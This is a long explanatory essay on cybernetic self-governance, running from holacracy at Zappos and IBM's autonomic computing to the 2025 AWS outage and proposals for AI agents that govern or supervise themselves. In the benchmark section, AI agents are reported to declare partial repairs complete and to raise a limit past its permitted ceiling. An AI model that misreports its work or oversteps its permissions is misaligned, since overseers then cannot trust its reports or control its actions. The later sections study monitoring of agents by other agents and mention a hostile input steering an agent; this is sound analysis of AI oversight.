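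In 1983, the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner concluded that since law can't directly control what happens inside other systems, it should prompt them to regulate themselves. He called this reflexive law. Labor law often works this way when it determines who may bargain and how, but leaves wages to employers and unions. The European Union's eco-management scheme, created in 1993, applies a similar idea to pollution. Participating companies review their effects on the environment, set their own targets, audit their progress and publish a statement, which an independent verifier checks.

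Taken literally, the claim that law can only prompt is either wrong or empty. Refineries stopped selling leaded petrol because governments banned it. Luhmann's followers could answer that the refineries were responding to the ban through their own calculations. But then every successful command counts as a prompt, and lawmakers have no reason under the theory to prefer one method over another. Teubner's advice makes more sense as a rule of thumb. A direct order works well when the state knows what outcome it wants and can measure it, as with lead in petrol. Otherwise, as with a fair wage for every trade, it may do better to regulate the procedure. The eco-management scheme is also weaker evidence for self-governance than it looks, because it is voluntary and the companies that care least about pollution can stay out.

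### The Coordinator

After the coup, Flores, who had brought Beer to Chile, spent three years in prison and then moved to California. There he worked with Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, on a theory of management that borrowed from Maturana's biology and the philosophy of language. They held that people use language mainly to coordinate what they do, by making requests and promises.

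Flores also changed his mind about information. In 1972 he was helping to build a system to supply managers across a whole economy with up-to-the-minute data. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) wrote that such systems had largely failed, because insufficient or stale data had never been the main problem.

His company's program, The Coordinator, ran on office computers and replaced the usual command for writing a message with a choice of actions. Suppose a finance director needs a report for a Thursday meeting. She selects "Request", types what she wants, and enters dates for a reply, the finished report and a reminder. The analyst who receives the request can promise to do the report, make a counter-offer, decline, or reply that the report is already done. If he promises, "Decline" disappears from his menu, and his main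 options are to report completion or to cancel, with or without a new promise.

The program tracked which moves were possible next without trying to interpret anyone's sentences. It could list everything a person had promised and everything others still owed them. In cybernetic terms, the agreed date was a reference value, the list showed the gap, and a person had to close it. Unlike a thermostat, the analyst had helped set the target.

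How large a part the employee played depended on whether he could safely say no. Flores and colleagues counted a nod, a silence or the words "You're the boss" as promises, so the record would show that an employee who dared not refuse had agreed. They recognized some of the problem. They designed mainly for offices where people already accepted who had authority over what, and found that the program worked best where users knew which requests they could decline without harm.

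By 1988, businesses were widely using the program in sales, finance, planning and general management. Some users disliked having to label their messages. When programmers adapted it for Italy, they learned to avoid the Italian word for "request", because "only the government requests", while other people invite.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, made the best-known criticism. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she argued that the program brought with it "an agenda of discipline and control". Its designers had decided what kinds of things people could say to one another at work, and the program kept a record that colleagues and managers could later use against them. She also saw a contradiction in Flores and colleagues promising to calm a "panicked, confused atmosphere" while designing for offices where authority was already settled. In her view,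 that made the program a tool for reproducing the existing order.

Winograd replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994) by comparing the program to bookkeeping. His grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, taking money out for purchases and putting customers' payments in. As the business grew, he needed proper accounts, and a firm with 10,000 employees can't let each one keep accounts in their own way. Standard categories also let strangers work together. Winograd agreed with Suchman, however, that designers need the people whose work they are describing to participate.

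Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answered that she did not object to categories themselves. She wanted to know who chose them and whose interests they served, and she thought The Coordinator presented managers' concerns as everyone's. She acknowledged that she had based her critique on the designers' writings and had not studied the program in use.

The limited evidence about its use doesn't fully support either of them. Suchman cites field reports that people adopted some features and ignored others, which suggests that the discipline was weaker in practice than on paper. Winograd reports that this kind of software did much better at managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than at organizing conversations among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Flores and colleagues had called requests and promises universal, so their theory doesn't obviously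 explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that engineering changes already went through fixed steps and approvals, which the software could track.

### Sociocracy

Gerard Endenburg, a Dutch electrical engineer, was more interested in who makes the rules. He had attended a school run by Kees Boeke, a pacifist educator who had adapted the Quaker practice of seeking the agreement of a whole meeting instead of counting votes. When Endenburg took over his family's electrical company in Rotterdam in the late 1960s, he combined this practice with what he knew about feedback to create the modern form of sociocracy.

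Its basic rule is consent, which means a policy passes when no member of the group has a serious, reasoned objection. Members don't have to think it is the best policy, only that they can work with it. Endenburg saw an objection as a sign that the policy would push part of the company outside the limits within which it can function.

Suppose a workshop is choosing a starting time. The assembly team can start at any time from 6:30 to 8:00, the storekeeper can't supply parts before 7:30, and one fitter has to take a child to school and can't arrive before 7:45. A majority might vote for 7:00, and the assembly team would stand around waiting for parts. Under consent, the group has to look for a time everyone can manage, which here is any time from 7:45 to 8:00. Sometimes no such time exists, and the group must change something else or leave things as they are.

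The method needs small groups. If each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, it passes at the first attempt 66% of the time in a group of 8 (0.95⁸) but only 13% of the time in a group of 40 (0.95⁴⁰). Endenburg therefore divided the company into circles, each responsible for its own area, and linked each circle to the one above it through two people. The higher circle chooses one of them to lead the lower circle's work, and the lower circle elects the other to represent it. Both take part in the higher circle's decisions, and each can object. Leaders still make everyday decisions on their own, within the agreed policies.

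The second link addresses a weakness in Beer's model. In Chile, factory workers depended on engineers and managers to pass on the workers' knowledge. In a sociocratic company, a circle has a representative in the circle above whom the circle's boss did not choose, and this representative can block a policy.

Endenburg's supporters often tell a story from the 1970s, when Dutch shipbuilding collapsed and his firm faced large layoffs. An employee suggested that the threatened workers first spend some time looking for new customers. The proposal went up through the circles, the company tried it, and the new work saved most of the jobs. If the story is accurate, it is a good example of both information and authority moving upward. But it comes from people who promote the method, and a sensible employer with an ordinary suggestion box might have done the same. Other Dutch companies, schools and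 housing communities have since adopted sociocracy. They chose it, so their experience can't show how it would work among people who didn't want it.

### Holacracy at Zappos

Zappos tried something similar on about 1,500 people, many of whom had not asked for it. It used holacracy, a stricter set of rules inspired by sociocracy and created by Brian Robertson, the head of a software company. *How a Radical Shift Left Zappos Reeling* (Reingold, 2016) describes how it worked there. Employees held several "roles" instead of one job, and circles replaced teams. Each circle had a "lead link", who could ask people to do things but not order them. Governance meetings settled who was responsible for what, and tactical meetings kept the work moving. Anyone could raise a "tension", meaning a gap between how things were and how they could be.

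Tony Hsieh, the chief executive, heard Robertson speak in 2012 and started with the human resources department in early 2013. He hoped to make the company more like a city, which runs without a central planner.

The rules changed some decisions. Derek Noel, who worked in customer service, wanted to join the company culture team, but his manager had blocked the move. Under holacracy the manager could no longer do that, and Noel ended up planning events. Another employee proposed allowing dogs in the office. One test for a proposal was whether it was "safe enough to try", so people could no longer block it just because they disliked it. Hsieh himself opposed the idea, but dogs were allowed, with separate zones for people with allergies.

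Authority over more important matters was harder to redistribute. Employees each had 100 "people points" to divide among their circles, and some said they couldn't get lead links to approve as many points as they needed. People without enough work went to "the Beach", where coaches discussed their passions with them. Under a later version of the process, those who still hadn't joined another circle after two weeks of "transition support" left the company. So lead links could still affect whether someone had a job, even though they couldn't give orders. When Reingold sat in on a training circle's meeting, the lead link did almost all the talking.

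By March 2015, Hsieh had adopted the language of Frederic Laloux, a consultant whose book *Reinventing Organizations* calls self-managing companies "teal". That month, he told employees to commit to self-management or leave with generous severance pay. According to HR Dive, 210 of the 1,503 employees, or 14%, took the first offer. People working on Super Cloud, a project to move the website onto Amazon's systems, had until January 2016 to decide, and 50 of them left. HR Grapevine's *Zappos CEO Tony Hsieh explains why 18% of staff quit* (2016) puts the total at 260, or 18%. That is 17% of 1,503, so the 18% is probably based on a smaller headcount. Reingold adds that a further 11% left without a package, for a total of 29% in about a year.

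French (2016) attributed the departures to the unorthodox management style, which must be partly right. But the offer also paid employees a lot to leave. Some who took it may have wanted to leave anyway, and some who hated holacracy may have stayed because they needed the job. Nobody can tell how many left because of holacracy without knowing how many would have taken the same money to leave an ordinary employer.

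Zappos's scores fell on 48 of the 58 questions in *Fortune*'s survey of the best companies to work for, and the company dropped off the list for the first time in eight years. One of the worst results was on whether managers avoided playing favorites, although holacracy was supposed to get rid of office politics. Yet Hsieh said operating profits were the highest ever. Zappos was also changing its sales strategy and moving its website at the time, so the survey shows that employees were unhappy but not how much of this was due to holacracy.

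Zappos gradually moved away from pure holacracy. Quartz reports that the company brought back managers and dropped the rigid meetings but kept the circles. John Bunch, who had helped lead the rollout, said the company had met "big challenges" in its business results and needed to refocus employees on customers. Beer would probably have diagnosed a weak System 4, the function that monitors an organization's environment, since holacracy's meetings dealt mainly with the company's internal arrangements.

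*Zappos's Evolution* (Minnaar, 2021) describes what replaced it. From March 2017, circles operated as small businesses that sold services to one another and to outside customers. Around September 2018, they began to earn their budgets from these customers instead of receiving them from above. In early 2019, the leadership set three limits: a circle had to respect the company's values, give excellent service and cover its costs. Within these limits, it could do more or less what it wanted, and it kept half of any additional revenue. One customer's phone call led a team to start a business selling clothes for people with disabilities.

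This is ordinary self-regulation, in which the leadership chooses the reference values and the circles decide how to meet them. It may well have suited the company better. But the evidence is thin, because Minnaar co-founded a consultancy that promotes such structures, and his account relies heavily on Rachel Murch, who introduced the internal market.

### What the theory contributed

Holacracy's record elsewhere shows that a committed owner isn't enough to make it work. About 300 companies used it in 2016, according to Reingold, but Medium, an online publisher, gave it up that year. The Downtown Project, Hsieh's own development company in Las Vegas, had given it up in 2014, even though Hsieh was a very committed owner. Robertson argued that companies need five to ten years to absorb the system and said he didn't measure success by "the actual end results", but by those standards almost no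 failure would count against it.

It is clearer that small groups and willing members matter. Consent becomes much harder to reach as a group grows, for the arithmetical reason above. Willingness matters because the methods depend on people speaking up at meetings and keeping promises that no one can force them to keep. Zappos tried to get willing members by paying the others to leave, and the low survey scores suggest this didn't work very well.

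Fox's 2023 thesis, *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, examines organizations with more favorable conditions. Its five cases, mostly small, are Common Knowledge, Premium Collective, HyperGroove, the British wholefood cooperative Suma and the Irish ecovillage Cloughjordan. Fox used interviews, documents, observation and personal experience to study how cybernetics fits with participatory democracy.

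Even there the theory caused trouble. Fox writes of "VSM fatigue" and of knowledge "priesthoods", and warns that the model's technical language can create inequalities of power. If only three members of a cooperative can tell System 3 from System 4, they will probably have more than their share of influence over any reorganization based on the model. Fox's remedy is "low cybernetics", which explains the ideas in plain terms suited to the group. Practitioners have explained Beer's model with a doughnut at Suma, and elsewhere with a bicycle and a jellyfish. Fox also wants organizations to provide "spaces of dissent", since a group that aims only for agreement may stop hearing from people who disagree.

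These cases can't show that cybernetics made anyone more democratic. Suma's workers had the right to make decisions because they owned the business, not because of any cybernetic diagram. Fox lists the limited size and range of the organizations among the study's weaknesses. A better test would follow similar cooperatives with and without training in cybernetics for several years, then compare how good their decisions were and what share of their members stayed involved.

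The theory's most useful contribution so far is probably Endenburg's double link, which gives people at the bottom a way to stop a bad policy as well as to report on it. The consent rule owes at least as much to the Quakers as to cybernetics, and neither rule requires its users to believe anything about observers or autopoiesis. But both require that the person at the top can't withdraw them at will. Hsieh lost the argument about the dogs, but he had introduced holacracy by his own decision, and the employees who disagreed with it were offered money but had no vote on it.

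## Did computer systems learn to manage themselves?

Computer systems ought to be easier to run by feedback than organizations, whose members can hide information or leave. Soviet managers hid spare capacity from their ministries, and hundreds of Zappos employees left. In 2001 IBM proposed "autonomic computing", in which administrators would set high-level objectives and systems would manage themselves. Software now routinely restarts failed programs and replaces lost machines without human help. But people still set its targets and have to take over when the self-managing software goes wrong.

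### IBM's proposal

IBM thought computing was becoming too complex for people to manage. Large databases had hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune, and a team of programmers could take weeks to find the cause of a serious fault. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's plan for systems that would manage themselves. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Beer had modeled a company on the whole nervous system, including the brain, which chooses goals. IBM borrowed only the autonomic part and left the goals to administrators.

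The proposal had four aims. Systems would configure themselves, so that a new server could join an online shop and the other components would adjust to it. They would optimize themselves by continually changing their settings to run faster or more cheaply. They would heal themselves by detecting, diagnosing and repairing faults. They would also protect themselves against attacks and against failures that spread from one component to the next.

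An "autonomic manager" would manage each component by repeating four steps: monitor, analyze, plan and execute. All four use a shared store of knowledge, so engineers call the loop MAPE-K. Suppose an online shop runs on five servers that can each handle 200 requests a second. One server crashes while the shop is getting 900 requests a second.

In the monitoring step, the manager detects that the server has stopped answering and that pages are loading more slowly. In the analysis step, it compares these readings with its goal of loading every page within half a second. The four remaining servers can handle 800 requests a second, 100 fewer than the shop needs. A broken network link would also make the server seem to have failed, so the manager tests the connection from another machine before treating the server as failed.

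The knowledge store lists a spare machine that takes two minutes to start. The manager therefore plans to hold back 100 requests a second from search-engine crawlers, start the shop's software on that machine, and then send it a fifth of the traffic. It executes the plan and returns to monitoring. If pages still load slowly, it repeats the loop or alerts a person.

The half-second limit is a reference value chosen by a person. Kephart and Chess wrote that people would still have to supply the goals, and warned that self-managing systems would "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake in them. If an administrator typed 0.05 seconds instead of 0.5, the shop's system might rent a hundred servers overnight. Kephart and Chess wanted systems to check for dangerous or impossible goals and, if necessary, to fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". This would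 have been a step toward self-governance, as would a later proposal to extend autonomic computing to legal and ethical compliance. But Kephart and Chess didn't explain where a computer would get its notions of acceptable behavior.

### The first decade

About 100 IBM researchers worked on the program. By the time Kephart reviewed its first decade in *Autonomic Computing* (2011), the field had produced more than 8,000 papers and 200 patents. He reported good progress on controlling individual components and on turning business goals into machine settings.

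Unity, a prototype data center that IBM researchers described in 2004, shows how the second of these worked. Each application had a contract that paid more for faster responses. Its manager used a model of the application to work out how much it would earn with one server, two servers and so on. A central arbiter then divided the servers to make total earnings as large as possible. Suppose a shop and a payroll service share four servers, and each needs at least one:

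| Servers for shop and payroll | Hourly earnings on a normal day | Hourly earnings during a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | $60 + $75 = $135 | $20 + $75 = $95 |
| 2 and 2 | $90 + $55 = $145 | $70 + $55 = $125 |
| 3 and 1 | $100 + $30 = $130 | $110 + $30 = $140 |

On a normal day the arbiter gives each application two servers, and during a sale it moves one from payroll to the shop without anyone having to order it. But the arbiter decides using only the payments in the contracts, so if the payroll contract puts too low a price on late salaries, employees will get paid late whenever there is a sale.

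Kephart also found large gaps. Few prototypes combined several of the four aims. Work on benchmarks had mostly stagnated, although the computer scientist David Patterson had warned that healing, configuration and protection would not advance without benchmarks. Research on how people interact with autonomic systems had never been common, and by Kephart's count it "became extinct in 2006", even though the field relied on people to set the goals. Engineers could control one feedback loop but didn't understand what happened when several interacted.

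Kephart also found no work that applied the principles of the autonomic nervous system. His earlier research on computer viruses had borrowed techniques from the immune system, but IBM had used the nervous system only to describe the effect it wanted. This didn't bother him. Beer's critics had called his use of the nervous system a mere analogy, which was an accurate description of IBM's use of it.

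Simon Dobson, who helped organize the field's main conference, had similarly concluded with his colleagues in 2010 that the field's achievements were impressive but its original vision remained unfulfilled. These judgments carry some weight because they came from people who had good reason to present the field as a success.

### What Kubernetes regulates

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, does much of what the autonomic manager did in the crashed-server example. An engineer declares that five copies of the shop's program should be running, and Kubernetes keeps five running. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, with the declared state as the setting on the dial.

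If one copy crashes, Kubernetes restarts it. If a whole machine fails, Kubernetes starts replacements elsewhere and sends customers only to the healthy copies. It can also reattach the lost machine's stored data to a replacement, according to the Kubernetes documentation on self-healing.

Ashby's law of requisite variety helps explain why this works so well. A program can crash for thousands of reasons, but Kubernetes can deal with many of them by discarding the failed copy and starting another. This one response works against many disturbances because engineers package the copies in a standard form that makes them interchangeable. They made the system easier to regulate instead of building a regulator as resourceful as a human administrator. Kephart noticed in 2011 that companies such as Google and Amazon could rely on highly standardized computing. Beer's factories and Zappos's employees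 were much harder to standardize.

A restart doesn't correct a mistake in the program. According to the Kubernetes documentation, underlying application problems "must be addressed separately". If the shop's program charges the wrong price, Kubernetes will keep five copies running that all charge the wrong price. If the engineer declares 50 copies by mistake, it will try to run 50. This is a very useful kind of self-regulation to a given reference value, but Kubernetes can't check whether the declared state is a good one.

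### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, an automation failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted much of its Northern Virginia region. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage interrupted Prime streaming and Amazon Music and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet system that turns names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for directing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans, running independently in separate locations to make the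 system more resilient.

Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, but only once, before it started. That night one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. Suppose it was applying plan 100 and a second Enactor then picked up plan 140:

| Event | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|
| The first Enactor checks plan 100, starts applying it and gets held up | 99 |
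| The second Enactor quickly applies plan 140 everywhere | 140 |
| The first Enactor reaches the main address and applies plan 100 | 100 |
| The second Enactor's clean-up process deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

The deletion removed every address from the record, so programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region could no longer connect to it. A new plan would have restored the addresses, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying one.

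Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS, and by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure, they had restored the records. By then the failure had spread to the software that manages AWS's physical servers. That software has to keep renewing a kind of lease on each server, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

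Later that morning, automated health checks made the outage worse. AWS was putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy servers failed the checks. The system removed them, returned them when they passed, and removed them again. This overloaded the health checkers and triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which resolved the connection errors. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

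These were the interacting feedback loops that Kephart had warned about. Deleting old plans, retrying failed work and removing servers that fail a health check are sensible rules on their own. The engineers could end the outage because they saw that the automation had become part of the problem and had the authority to turn it off. Afterward, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and planned to limit how much capacity a failover can remove.

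The outage shows that adding more copies of a regulator gives little protection against a flaw they share. But one outage doesn't show that people would do the job better. No staff could keep hundreds of thousands of records up to date by hand, and AWS doesn't publish a report each time its automation repairs something.

### Can language models fulfil the vision?

Kubernetes can restart a program but can't work out why it keeps failing. A language model can read error messages, suggest a cause and try a repair, so researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can diagnose these failures.

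In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, named after the 2003 article, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models could make that vision a reality. They gave agents based on GPT-4 Turbo control of a demonstration online sock shop, then broke a program, overloaded a processor or increased the traffic. An agent managing a single service correctly judged whether the service was meeting its targets in 74% of cases, found the cause of the problem in 50% and fixed it in 25%. With a second agent coordinating several services, the share fixed rose to 42%, though each figure comes from only nine runs. In a simpler task, an agent that had to bring processor use below 30% of the limit tried lowering the limit, and the service stopped working.

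Newer models do much better. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 constructed failures, from wrong settings to faulty disks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.7% of runs. On 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests had left out, its success rate was only 28.2%. That rate rose to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances to the same 13 problems. The disturbances should have made the problems harder, so neither figure is very precise.

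Some of these problems reproduced the kind of collapse that hit Amazon's server manager. In one, a service waited only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retried up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown set off a flood of retries that continued after the original cause was gone. Agents reliably found the application's part in these failures, but none identified both of the interacting causes. They sometimes repaired failures they had misdiagnosed, with success rates from 22% to 62% depending on the agent and the conditions. A regulator can evidently work without a correct model of the fault, though every agent did considerably better when its diagnosis was correct.

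Running a system continuously is harder than making a single repair. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time, and called on the agents every two minutes. The best method combined a rule-based alert system with one language model call per round, and scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5, ahead of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the test removed them. These results probably understate what AI can do, because Tian and colleagues didn't use the strongest models and deliberately made faults arrive faster than usual.

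*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest AI agents on 20 repair tasks, with an hour for each attempt. After the agent had finished, hidden tests measured the service under continuing traffic and checked that the repair would last and that the agent had stayed within its permissions. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

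Agents often failed even when they found the right repair. Across all ten models, they carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts but failed 672 of them. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often leaving duplicate records or a backlog of work. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, for example by fixing a connection limit and then raising it past the permitted ceiling. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those complete. More reasoning hardly helped. For the eight models with five effort settings, going from the lowest to the highest raised the success rate from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

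## What is claimed today for AI that governs itself from the inside?

The agents in those repair tests pursued goals that people had set. Some researchers and engineers want AI systems to govern more of their own behavior by consulting rules before they act, monitoring their own reasoning or supervising one another. Nearly all these proposals leave the choice of goals to people, so most of the self-governance they describe is self-regulation with a lot of interpretation added. The interpretation is new, because a thermostat doesn't have to work out what its owner meant.

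The proposals put the governing in four different places:

| Where the governing happens | What the AI system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| In the trained model | Applies principles it learned in training | Which principles to train in |
| In an agent's reasoning | Reads rules and judges each planned action | The rules, and the cases it refers to them |
| Between agents | Watches other agents for bad behavior | What counts as bad behavior |
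| In compliance software | Allows or blocks each action automatically | The rules and all high-stakes cases |

### In the trained model

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The method uses a list of principles written by people. During training, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against the principles and revises it, and the developers train it on the revisions. They then train it further through reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI system. For example, if a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, the model might first draft a threatening letter, then criticize the threats and revise its answer to explain how to give lawful notice. After many such examples, the model tends to give the revised kind of answer on its first attempt, even without a specific rule about landlords.

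The best argument for training values into a model is that they can influence everything it writes, whereas a filter catches only what its designers thought to look for. However, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Before You Act* that such training makes compliance probable rather than certain. The self-criticism also happens during training, so the finished model doesn't necessarily check each new answer.

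*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) argues that an AI system should keep checking itself while it works. The paper says a system has metacognition if it monitors, evaluates, controls and adapts its own activity, and doesn't claim that such a system is conscious. It calls self-governance "effective" if it makes the system's work more reliable, useful and accountable, and "bounded" if the work stays within limits that depend on the evidence, the uncertainty and the system's authority to give advice.

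Their main example is a loan applicant rejected by an automated classifier. Suppose a second system calculates that the classifier would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €4,000 more a year. Before passing this on, the second system should assess whether the applicant could realistically earn that much and whether the bank might change its classifier in the meantime. It can then present the advice, qualify it, revise it, refer it to someone or withhold it. If applicants follow the advice and the bank still refuses them, the second system should tighten its limits for later cases.

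Ji and colleagues define the point at which the system should stop working on its answer as

m* = inf{k ≥ 0 : y(t+k) is sufficient for g under L}

This is the earliest step k at which the answer y is good enough for the goal g within the limits L. The formula takes the goal and the limits as given. It doesn't specify how to recognize a sufficient answer, and a system that judges this badly will stop too early, as the repair agents did. If no answer is sufficient, there is no stopping point unless declining to answer counts as an answer.

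Ji and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that self-correction by current models is fragile and often needs outside help. They also allow for regulation by tools, users or whole organizations as well as by the model. This makes their position easier to defend but weakens it as a claim about governing from the inside. Ordinary human supervision would qualify as self-governance if, for example, a loan officer who reviews every recommendation is considered part of the system.

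### In the agent's reasoning

Bandara and colleagues built an agent that must consult rules before every action with consequences. The rules come in four layers: global rules for all agents, rules for one workflow, rules for one agent, and temporary rules for situations such as emergencies. An action has to satisfy all of them, and if layers conflict, the higher one prevails. The agent states what it intends to do and reasons about whether the rules permit it. It then proceeds, changes its plan or escalates the decision to a person, and it records its reasons.

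They tested this on a system that manages supplies for supermarkets. One of its seven rules required human approval for orders above $10,000, and another allowed contact only with suppliers in a verified registry. They ran four scenarios ten times each, with different wording:

| Planned action | Correct decision | Correct runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a store's sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 seconds |
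| Place a $45,000 order | Escalate to a manager | 9 of 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| Contact a supplier missing from the registry | Switch to a verified supplier | 9 of 10 | 0.9 seconds |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate to a manager | 10 of 10 | 0.6 seconds |

The agent escalated 19 of the 20 runs that called for it, and Bandara and colleagues emphasize that all 19 escalations were justified. In the remaining run, the agent failed to escalate a $45,000 order that two separate rules required a person to approve. That scenario was run only ten times, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

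In both of its errors, the agent found the right rules and noticed the conflict, but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. Bandara and colleagues cite evidence that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex can recite a rule and still fail to follow it. One line of ordinary code that holds every order above $10,000 would have stopped the order. The researchers recommend adding such a fixed check wherever a company needs certainty.

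They conclude more broadly that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than as an outside constraint, but they didn't test this against an outside system. Instead they compared their framework with eight others on a checklist of seven features, including a basis in neuroscience, and only their own had all seven. They do report that AgentSpec, which intercepts an agent's actions from outside, prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. AgentSpec was tested on different tasks, so the figures can't settle which approach is better.

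It is also debatable whether this agent's rules are internal. A separate server stores them, and another program inserts them into the agent's instructions before each step. Bandara and colleagues admit that there is "No genuine internalization", because the model reads the rules afresh every time. Storing the rules outside the model lets managers inspect and change them without retraining it. But it also weakens the analogy with employees, since the psychological research the paper cites finds that people comply more reliably with rules they have internalized.

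### Between agents

In a third group of proposals, some agents supervise others. *The Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "Agent for Agent" and compares it to the independent regulatory bodies in a constitutional state. A governing agent would collect logs and records of other agents' actions, look for suspicious patterns and write reports that people could audit. On a shopping site, for example, it could identify automated accounts and stop them from distorting the recommendations shown to real customers. This approach is attractive because an agent can read far more logs than a person can.

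Neither of their two case studies includes a governing agent, so they don't show whether one agent can catch another's misconduct. In the first, an agent used two million tokens (small pieces of text) trying to break into a deliberately vulnerable web system, and succeeded only after it received structured guidance. Human engineers got in by identifying the software version and looking up its known flaws. In the second, an agent wrote a program for analyzing network traffic in 68 seconds. Both cases compare agents with people, and the model they used is now well out of date.

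Zhang and colleagues also assume that a working agent's actions strictly follow its policy and that any deviation comes from a detectable fault. The supermarket agent is a counterexample, because changes in wording alone led it to a different decision under the same rules.

The value of a second agent depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a working agent makes a serious error in 2% of tasks and the supervising agent misses one error in ten. Then 0.2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If both agents run on the same model and misread the same instructions, the supervisor might miss half the errors, and the figure rises to 1%. Amazon's three Enactors shared a flaw like this. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a design for governing AI agents in large companies, therefore recommends using different underlying models where a failure would be serious.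 Somebody must still tell the supervising agent what to look for and check that it does.

### In compliance software

Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, makes the most practical case in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, an essay on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. His team ran a platform that delivered two million messages a second, including regulatory notices, in 47 markets, and every new algorithm triggered weeks of legal and compliance review. He proposed "autonomic governance", in which software would enforce policies, adapt to changing risks and correct violations without waiting for people. His examples include systems that quarantine suspicious payments and systems that suspend trading in a cryptocurrency when they detect manipulation. He says these systems have processed billions in value more reliably than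 manual review, but he gives no error rates.

A reader objected that governing requires a separation of powers, and said that putting governance inside the system it governs is like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. The reader also rejected Chandel's comparison with Kubernetes, because restarting a crashed program is nothing like refusing someone medical coverage. The reader suspected that the real result would be deregulation.

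Chandel replied that his argument was "not to let AI govern itself", but to build AI that is bound by human rules. Regulators, lawyers and ethicists would write the rules, and software would apply them to routine matters such as fraud detection. The system would have to stop and call a person in any high-stakes case. The essay had gone further by proposing systems that "interpret and enforce evolving policies without human mediation". The reply is easier to defend, but it describes self-regulation. It also leaves a problem of scale. If one message in a million needed human judgment, Chandel's old platform would refer two cases a second, or about 173,000 a day.

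### Speed, unforeseen cases and inside knowledge

Chandel's argument from speed is the most persuasive one the proposals share. People can't approve each of millions of payments before it goes through, so a machine has to apply the rules, which is the role of R in Ashby's terms. This doesn't mean that a machine should also write or approve the rules, which is C's role and often doesn't have to be done fast. The delays that frustrated Chandel came from reviewing new algorithms, and a company can spend three weeks on that review and still run the approved algorithm at full speed.

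A second argument is that an agent that understands the purpose of a rule can apply it to cases the rule's author didn't foresee. An employee who knows why customer data is confidential won't read it aloud on a train, even if the policy mentions only email. This is an advantage of language models over fixed code, but Bandara and colleagues' evidence for it is weak. They say their agent generalized to a case its rule didn't explicitly cover, in which a hostile input steered it toward an unverified supplier. The rule allowed contact only with suppliers in the registry, so it did cover the case, and a simple lookup would have been enough. Better evidence would come from cases the written rules omit, with independent judges deciding the right action beforehand.

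The third argument is that a system has access to its own internal states. Ji and colleagues cite research that looks for signs of truthfulness and uncertainty in a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues add that some failures start in the agent's own reasoning, such as when it keeps repeating a useless step, and that feedback from the environment can't correct them. However, an outside program can also spot repeated commands in a log, and a developer can read a model's internal activity without relying on the model's own reports. So the argument supports using internal information, but it doesn't show that the system should evaluate itself. The argument is stronger for a customer who uses a model over the internet and can't look inside it.

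### What the new proposals take from Ashby and Beer

Telukunta and colleagues make the most ambitious use of Ashby. They argue from his law of requisite variety that unaided human oversight of many agents fails "mathematically, not managerially". Their proposed test for a team of supervisors is

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

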